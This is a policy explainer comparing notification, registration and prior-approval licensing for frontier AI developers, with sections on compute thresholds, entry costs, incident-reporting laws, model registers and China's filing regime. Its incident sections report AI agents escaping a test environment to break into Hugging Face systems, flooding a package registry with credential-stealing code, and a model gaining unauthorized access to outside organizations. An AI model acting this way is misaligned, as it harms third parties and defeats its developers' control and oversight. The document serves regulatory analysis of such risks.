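# Notification, Registration and Prior-Approval Licensing for Frontier AI Developers

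## The three tiers and what separates them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, and legislators worry that one could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack with little human direction, or escaping its developer's control. A government that wants to oversee these models can impose three kinds of duty. Notification requires a developer to tell an authority what it is doing. Registration requires it to join an official list before it operates. Prior approval, also called licensing, forbids it from training or releasing a model until an authority has assessed the case and given permission.

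Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent body would license the most advanced models. The states that have since legislated chose lighter rules. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Proposals in Congress cover more of the range. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a provision that would let the government block a model's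 release and let the company challenge that decision in federal court.

### What happens if the authority says nothing

Most of these rules fall into one of three tiers, depending on whether and when a developer may act without a response from the authority. Under notification, the developer may act immediately, while under registration it may act as soon as its filing is complete. Under prior approval, it must wait for the authority's consent.

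Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) make much the same legal distinction in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They describe a license as authorizing an activity that the law otherwise prohibits, normally after officials deliberate. They describe registration as closer to "a check-the-box activity" that lets the government monitor a set of activities and respond when something goes wrong.

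The name a statute gives a requirement is a poor guide to its tier. American pesticide makers must "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs each product's costs and benefits before approving it, so registration works as a license. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure rule can also work as a licensing scheme or a ban if complying with it is expensive enough.

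### One model under each tier

Alder, an imaginary company, has no frontier model on the market. It plans to start training one on March 1, finish on July 1, use it internally over the summer, and sell access to it from September 1.

Under a notification rule, Alder sends the authority a form around March 1 with the size of the planned run, and another before September with its test results. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, list what such filings might include: the computing power used, key facts about the training data and the model's design, performance on benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests, and the developer's risk management and security practices. Alder doesn't need approval. An official may call with questions, but training continues in the meantime, and if no call comes, Alder launches on September 1. If the test results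 alarm the official, the authority can intervene only if it also has a stop power, meaning legal authority to suspend or restrict a model that would otherwise be free to operate.

Registration is similar to notification in most respects. Alder files similar information, perhaps pays a fee, and updates the entry when the facts change. An official checks that the form is complete but does not assess whether the model is safe. Unlike notification, registration bars Alder from proceeding without an entry. Toner and Fist describe a registry in which a model must be listed before anyone may legally use, sell or buy it. If Alder must wait for an official to confirm the entry, and the official has no deadline, the official can block the model through delay, much as a licensing board could by withholding approval. A statute can prevent this by making the entry effective on receipt of a complete filing.

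Under prior approval, the authority controls when a developer can train and sell a model. Alder might apply in the autumn before training, with a risk assessment and a plan for protecting the model from theft. If the authority has not answered by March 1, training cannot start and the chips sit idle. Alder applies again in July, this time with test results. The reviewers can ask for more tests, attach conditions or refuse, and if they have not decided by September 1, Alder may not sell the finished model. Vaccine makers in the United States work under a regime of this kind. They submit their clinical data, then wait while the Food and Drug Administration reviews it and sometimes inspects the factory. Developers update software constantly, and Guha and colleagues note that a licensing authority must also decide when an update is substantial enough to need a new application.

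The law may not describe what developers actually do. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. If developers wait for government consent that no statute requires, the result is de facto licensing.

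### Combining the tiers

A legislature need not pick one tier and stop. It can add a waiting period to a notification duty, so that the developer files and then holds off for a fixed time while the authority examines the case. It can also write a default into a licensing law, providing that an application succeeds if the authority misses its deadline. The main combinations look like this:

| Rule | If the authority stays silent | If the authority objects |
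|---|---|---|
| Notification alone | Developer proceeds at once | No effect, unless the developer has broken some other law |
| Notification with stop power | Developer proceeds at once | Authority can suspend or restrict the model |
| Notification with a waiting period | Developer proceeds when the period ends | Authority must use a stop power or go to court |
| Registration | Developer proceeds on a complete filing | Authority can reject only a defective filing |
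| Prior approval, silence counts as consent | Developer proceeds at the deadline | Developer may not proceed |
| Prior approval, silence counts as refusal | Developer keeps waiting | Developer may not proceed |

If the authority doesn't respond in time, the developer may proceed under either a waiting period or a license that the law grants by default. The two still differ in who has to make the case. The authority needs a reason to stop a developer during a waiting period, whereas a developer seeking a license has to satisfy the authority. This difference can decide the outcome when a model's dangers are uncertain, as they are for most new frontier models.

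One law can also apply different tiers to different products. All American makers of medical devices must register and list what they sell, and some higher-risk devices also need approval before sale.

### The older scale of regulatory tools

The same choices arise in regulation outside AI. *Regulation* (Ogus, 1994), a standard textbook, orders them from light intervention to heavy: information rules, then standards, then prior approval. Information rules require a supplier to tell buyers and others about a product's risks, and those people decide how to respond. Standards let a firm act without permission, but the firm commits an offense if its product falls short. A performance standard fixes the result and leaves the method to the firm, while a specification standard fixes the method. Under prior approval, the regulator checks the firm before it acts.

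Notification and registration sit near the light end, though they are not quite disclosure in Ogus's sense, because the information goes to an official rather than a customer. A finer classification by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center lists reporting, permitting, pre-market notice and pre-market approval as separate forms of regulation. A reporting duty alone sets no safety standard, so if Alder files every report on time and then releases a dangerous model, it has complied. A legislature that wants more must add a standard, such as the duty of care in the Senate draft, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

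The case against prior approval is mostly about its economic costs. Ogus (2001), in *Regulatory Institutions and Structures*, counts the expense of scrutinizing every application, the losses from delay, and the harm to the public if firms use the system to keep competitors out. The benefit of checking first must therefore be very large to justify prior approval, and Ogus, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, finds two situations where it may be. One is the risk of catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident, where punishment afterwards is little comfort. The other is a product whose quality depends on too many factors to write into an enforceable standard, so officials do better to judge case by case.

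Frontier AI plausibly fits both descriptions, though it fits the second awkwardly. Guha and colleagues treat the difficulty of writing standards as a reason to doubt licensing. A crash test works because engineers know how people drive cars, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed task to test it on. Case-by-case judgment helps only if reviewers can recognize a safe model, and how to do that for frontier models is still partly a research question. The risk of catastrophe is therefore the stronger argument for licensing, and it applies most to the few models that could plausibly cause one.

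### Which acts trigger the duty

Any tier needs a trigger, which is an act that the developer must report, register or get permission for. Four possible triggers occur at successive stages of a model's life.

The earliest point is the start of a large training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, considers licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. The argument for requiring a licence this early is that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it. But dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so in March nobody knows what Alder's model will be able to do. An authority can judge little beyond Alder's security and its plans for testing.

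Internal use comes next, starting July 1, when Alder's own staff can use the model for coding or research. A rule that applies only to release would not cover this. A company could even keep the model private permanently and sell only its output.

In a hosted release, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface while it runs on machines the developer controls. Alder can watch for misuse, patch the model or switch it off, so a stop order in October would still work. If Alder instead publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own hardware, and no order to Alder will bring the copies back. Anderljung and colleagues count both routes as broad deployment, but a rule that relies on stopping a model after release should make them separate triggers.

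Some duties arise from events that have no fixed place in this sequence: a major update, a serious incident, or the discovery of a dangerous capability in a model, as in the June House bill.

### Compute thresholds

A law must also define which models it covers. Most frontier rules start with a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under the rule. The threshold counts total operations, not operations per second, although people often use the abbreviation FLOPs for both. Suppose Alder trains on 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^26 operations over the 122 days from March 1 to July 1.

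CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, lists the compute thresholds now in use. The European Union's AI Act places basic duties on general-purpose models from 10^23 training operations and its heaviest duties on those from 10^25. California's S.B. 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act start at 10^26 and add a revenue test for the developer. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so the higher threshold covers far fewer models.

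Compute is a practical measure for setting thresholds. Alder can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an auditor can check the figure later. Toner and Fist observe that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. A high threshold also exempts small developers, since the largest training runs at the time of their workshops cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

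But compute is only an input, and the danger comes from the model's capabilities. Better algorithms and data can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations. Fine-tuning, better prompting and connections to other software can make a model more capable after the operations have been counted. A fixed threshold also encourages avoidance. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist recall that many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Alder could similarly end its run 30 days early. That would bring its total to about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and the model might be nearly as capable.

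The Epoch count may have the same problem. Its three largest models were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, though its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may have fallen below the threshold, but more likely outsiders lacked the figures to tell. The second explanation is a good reason to make developers report their own figures.

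Legislators have tried to address the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Drafters of the RAISE Act at one point added a category for distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, probably with the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind. They later removed it, and CSIS notes that it would have missed small, powerful models built with other techniques. The European approach seems more robust because the EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which triggers the full set of duties. Toner and Fist suggest adding criteria such as benchmark scores, development cost and number of users. Anderljung and colleagues treat compute only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

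### Entry cost

Compliance costs money in every tier, and the same expense can be much harder for a challenger to bear than for an incumbent. An incumbent already sells a frontier model, while a challenger is trying to enter the market and has little or no revenue from one. An entry cost is a cost that the challenger must bear to enter and that incumbents avoid, have already paid or can bear more easily.

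A uniform compliance cost favors incumbents. In a hypothetical example, a challenger called Alder expects to spend $200 million on development and estimates that it has a one-in-four chance of building a business worth $900 million. The expected value is $225 million, which justifies the investment. If every developer must also spend $30 million on compliance before release, Alder's total cost rises to $230 million, more than the expected value, and its investors withdraw. An incumbent that earns $2 billion a year pays the same $30 million, stays in the market and has one fewer rival. In general, a challenger enters only if *pV* exceeds *K* + *F*, where *p* is its probability of winning a business worth *V*, *K* is the development cost and *F* is the compliance cost.

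By the same arithmetic, a compliance cost of $1 million would not have changed Alder's decision. A firm that can afford a frontier training run can afford to file a notification, so a plain notification duty is unlikely to keep many serious challengers out.

Direct evidence from frontier AI is thin. Guha and colleagues expect disclosure duties to favor well-resourced firms. They cite a federal order that required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, which large agencies did more easily than small ones. That supports the point about fixed costs, though agencies do not compete for customers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that licensing could concentrate market power in a few wealthy companies, and says many of its concerns also apply to registration and disclosure.

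The entry cost depends mainly on three features of the rule's design. Delay is the time a challenger waits for an answer while still paying for chips and staff. Discretion is the extent to which approval depends on an official's judgment rather than a published test with a pass mark. Grandfathering exempts models already on the market, or gives them longer to comply, so a newcomer must meet requirements that its established rivals do not.

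## Writing a reporting duty

A reporting duty leaves the developer free to proceed, so its value depends on what officials learn and what they can do about it. The drafter has to decide what event triggers a report, what the report must contain, when it is due, who receives it, how much of it becomes public, and what the penalty is for failing to report.

The American federal government tried first. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs. The department surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September in the Federal Register (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The European Union and three states have since gone further, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026),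 a law firm's client alert, shows how closely the state laws resemble one another. The main differences are these:

| | US proposed rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Never took effect | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Event that triggers a report on a model | Plan to train above 10^26 operations | Knowledge that a model will meet the threshold | Release | Release | Release |
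| Deadline for incidents | No incident duty | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | Set by the Defense Production Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

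### Training, release or both

Commerce chose the earliest trigger. Each quarter, a company had to email the department if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Alder, the imaginary challenger that starts training on March 1, would have had to report its plans by October 15 of the previous year. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so officials would know who could train a covered model even if nobody had announced plans to train one.

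In Europe, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or after it becomes known that the model will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Alder's run would pass that threshold on its tenth day, but the two weeks would probably start much earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers allocate computing power in advance and so can foresee crossing the threshold.

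None of the three states requires developers to report training. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so Alder could train all spring without telling any of them. California and Illinois partly cover internal use by requiring quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

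Officials learn from an early notice that a training run exists, and they can learn from a later one what the model can do. The early notice can be a single email, so a drafter has little reason not to require both.

### Defining an incident

Incidents are harder to write into law than training runs, and lawmakers have little experience to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

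Within a year, the European definition proved difficult to apply to a real incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in-house, AI agents built on them escaped the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the roughly 1,200 agents in the incident, 700 joined the attack. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why the company may not have been required to do so.

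The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents". Legislators wrote the definition for AI products with a specific use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company has not put on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the attack.

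OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suspects the unclear definition was part of the reason.

California's definition has a different fault, because most of it applies only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A third category requires a catastrophe, such as $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence. A foreign state could therefore steal the weights of a leading model without triggering a report.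 Illinois enacted much the same list. A California executive order has since directed state officials to recommend a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

A legislature can also postpone the problem by leaving the definition to an agency. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took two years to propose a definition that relied on words such as "substantial" and "serious", then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. Companies had no duty to report until the rule was final, so more than three years after Congress acted, the law had produced no mandatory reports.

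The Institute for Law & AI would instead list events that a developer can observe: unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report each of these events whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

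This seems a better way to write the rule, and it would address part of the industry's complaint. A trade association official quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) objected that SB 53's reporting mandates were vague and would add to companies' operational burdens. The institute's proposal to include near misses as well needs more care. If models often get past minor controls during testing, a duty to report every case could make the serious ones hard to spot.

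### What goes in the report

Under Commerce's proposal, the developer's first notice only had to identify the activity. The department then sent questions, which the developer had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover security during training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of any red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws. Officials could add other questions about safety and national security, so they could ask a first-time developer different things from an established one.

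An Article 52 notice is narrower and must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Alder could attach arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission could reject them. If Alder did not notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative.

The states rely on documents that developers write themselves. A large developer publishes, and must follow, a safety framework explaining how it identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. Its transparency reports summarize its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

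A reporting duty is weaker when the developer decides how hard to look for problems. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct. A developer that tests less therefore has less to disclose. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) similarly warns that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until governments can verify such claims, a drafter could at least require a minimum set of tests and ask for the actual results instead of a summary.

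A reporting duty like this need not cost much. Commerce estimated that its rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million, which is too little to change a decision like Alder's to enter the market, even if one developer bore all of it. The estimate is rough because Commerce made it before the rule had operated, and it covers the time needed to answer questions but not to run tests.

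Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for the overlapping parts of the Illinois law.

### Deadlines

A developer that has just lost control of an agent may not know within three days what happened, but it can still report that there was an incident. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. CSIS notes that the deadline in the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, depends on the severity of the incident.

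A short deadline works best with a compulsory follow-up report, which California's SB 53 does not require. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the first report under SB 53 can be very brief. The developer gives the date and a "short and plain" description of the incident, and states why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use. Commerce's proposal was stricter, giving a company 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to answer further questions.

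### Who reads it, and who else finds out

California and Illinois send incident reports to agencies that usually prepare for disasters such as floods and fires. The AI Office has more specialist help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser who supports model testing. Illinois can charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs. It would be sensible to spend some of that money on people who can interpret the filings, because the quarterly summaries may otherwise go unread.

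Commerce would have kept every submission confidential. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details, and it may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking what a developer says. The states publish frameworks and transparency reports but keep individual incident reports private. California releases only an annual aggregate of its incident reports. Its officials may share the reports with the federal government and some state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, who could make the most immediate use of them.

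Employees can offer another check. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for them.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that legislators in California and New York considered and dropped. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may insist that the auditor read it on site and take no notes.

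The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Both Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues read this as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), limits it to the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, the auditor might never check whether the developer reported its incidents. A developer with a weak framework could pass on either reading by following that framework.

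The audit's larger defect is that the state may never see the full report. The developer receives the report first and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then publishes the redacted version and sends the state the same one. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. Sending the full report to the state in confidence would fix this without exposing anything to competitors.

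### Penalties and the power to act

The state fines are small for companies of this size. By contrast, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

Officials' powers to act on an alarming report probably matter more. SB 53 does not authorize California's emergency office to require a technical investigation. The state's justice department has general investigative powers, but the Institute for Law & AI recommends that the emergency office also be able to compel records and testimony and examine the systems concerned. The European Commission can already demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market.

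The European Commission has used its enforcement powers gradually since they began on August 2, 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal technical discussions the Commission's "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests indicated that the office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria, which also determine whether they owe an Article 52 notice. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

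In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal probes that month.

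The Commission's power to go further against the two companies is disputed. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Drafters of a new law can avoid this dispute by applying both the reporting duty and the investigative powers to models in testing and internal use.

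## Setting up a register of developers and models

A register gives officials a complete list of covered developers or models to check against, whereas under a reporting duty they may never learn about developers that don't report. Every covered developer or model must be on the register, so an official who finds one missing has found an offense and doesn't have to prove anything about the model's safety. Developers must also keep their entries current, while a one-off report starts to go out of date as soon as it is submitted. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) compare model registration with company registration, which requires each company to name an agent who can receive legal papers. Without a named agent, a government may struggle even to start a lawsuit.

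Registration also gives developers and models a status that others can check. A cloud provider could look up a developer before renting it chips, and a software company could look up a model before building on it. If the status can lapse or an official can suspend it, the authority has a sanction that costs the developer sales. This sanction can turn the register into a licensing system, depending on the grounds for using it.

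### The 2024 proposal for model registries

McKernon and colleagues propose national registers in which developers must enter a frontier model before giving the public access to it. As an example of where to set the bar, they would cover any model that meets one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word)
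- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10^23 training operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it demonstrably makes work in such a field easier

An entry would identify the developer and give the model's size, training compute, general architecture and hardware, along with the amount, type and origin of its training data. It would state whether the weights are public, how the developer protects them, what the model is for, and how the developer monitors it after release. It would also include the results of any evaluations the developer had run. Officials would keep nearly all of this confidential. The public could search for a model but learn only whether it was registered.

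The proposal sets the deadline at deployment because a developer cannot describe a model's capabilities reliably before then, and many experimental models never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm earlier. A register tied to deployment would have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Having developers file a short entry at the start of training and complete it before release would close most of this gap.

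Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department was then proposing, would put constant pressure on developers, and that annual updates would leave the register out of date. To limit paperwork, similar models could share an entry as a "family". A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by some margin, such as 20%. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a version that took 2.3 × 10^26 would usually need only its name added to the entry, while one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full submission. Every model in a family would have to meet the requirements that apply to its most capable member, which would discourage developers from putting all their models into one family.

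Enforcement would rest mainly on business customers, who would be fined if they used a covered model without checking that it was on the register. A developer that failed to register would therefore lose sales, and would also be fined a percentage of its turnover. This suits a small agency because thousands of customers would do most of the checking.

McKernon and colleagues insist that the register should not include a licensing test, because they consider evaluations and security standards for frontier AI too immature to support one. Developers would share the results of any tests they had run, but the register would not require them to run any particular test.

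Two details of the proposal fit awkwardly with this principle. The proposal suggests a "stamp of approval" that registered developers could display, which buyers might easily take as a finding that the model is safe. A plain registration number would show that a developer is registered without implying this. The proposal also recommends requiring evaluations for entry once better ones exist. A register can require developers to run tests and file the results, but if the model has to pass, the rule has become prior approval. A legislature should make that change openly instead of letting an agency make it by revising a form.

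### The FRONTIER Act and the New York statement

The two leading American texts are much less detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would forbid a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. New York has already enacted nearly the same wording in a section of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate published as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The governor signed the act's final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

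| | FRONTIER Act bill | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Names, addresses, major owners and three contacts | The same, plus any other information the state office requires |
| Renewal | Every year, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially | Every two years, or sooner for the same reasons |
| Fees | Enough to cover the cost of the register | A share of the cost of administering the whole frontier AI article |
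| Penalty for not filing | $10,000 a day | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges |
| Public list | Yes, without contact details | Yes, without contact details |

Both are registers of developers. The statement does not have to name any models or say how much compute went into them, so officials would know whom to contact but would have to learn what the company had built from other sources, mainly transparency reports. Filing should take very little work. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, but its lawyers will already know this.

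Neither text requires an official to accept the statement. The developer only needs to file it and pay, so it could start training the next day. Neither text lets officials suspend an entry because they are worried about a model, and the House bill puts its emergency orders in a separate section.

New York's version is easier to expand because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use those words to require test results or safety plans, and could then treat a statement without them as not filed. The House bill lets the responsible Commerce Department official prescribe the form and manner of the statement, but the bill itself specifies what the statement must contain.

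The fees differ in a similar way. The House bill would charge developers only for running the register. New York will charge them for all direct and indirect costs of administering its frontier AI rules, in "pro rata shares", without specifying what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $1.2 million. The smallest would owe less if shares were based on revenue.

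The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A developer that ignored the duty for a year would owe $3.65 million under the House bill and $365,000 in New York, plus the unpaid charges. But the House bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating the same section, and the drafters should say whether it applies to a missing statement. The section also allows the attorney general to seek an injunction, so a court could presumably order an unregistered developer to stop until it files, which would matter far more than a penalty of $10,000 a day.

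The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill is meant to override closely related state laws, including the RAISE Act. If the bill passes, developers may have to deal with one register instead of two.

### How filing became approval in China

China started with something close to plain registration. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required companies whose services could influence public opinion to file basic information and a self-assessment within 10 working days of launch. In 2023 the government extended this duty to generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the practice changed even though the legal text hardly did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, kept the old filing, which is largely a formality,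 and added a much harder one for generative AI services open to the public. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at a Chinese firm (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), confirms that generative AI products still need both filings.

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the newer procedure. The company obtains a form from the provincial internet office, prepares its documents and assesses its own model. It then submits the documents with test accounts, some with content filters on and some with them off. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, national officials repeat both steps, and only a company that passes both stages receives a filing number. A company that fails the provincial stage changes its documents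 or model and resubmits, while one that fails the national stage has to file again.

The documents include a security assessment report, a privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has governed the safety requirements since November 2025. Its main pass marks, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, are that at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable and that the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should refuse. The tests appear to be mostly about controlling content. The 2023 rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the regulator's main concern. China's experience therefore shows a great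 deal about how a filing duty can change but little about how to screen for catastrophic risk.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call the result registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes both Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators had created something like a license by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence since then favors Sheehan. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz assistant that "passed the review" of national authorities and was "approved for operation". The press also treats filing as approval, as Tate (2026) did in July in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*.

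Tech Jack Solutions says the generative AI filing takes three to six months. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a GMT8 Press report, gives an average of two months, which Beijing officials credited to one-on-one guidance at a February press conference. The two sources may count from different points. If Alder, the imaginary challenger, filed the day it finished training, July 1, a two-month wait would just allow its planned September 1 launch, while a six-month wait would delay the launch to January.

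An average may also miss the worst cases. Bit Wise explains that a company never fails outright, since it can always adjust the model and try again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies are still waiting or have given up.

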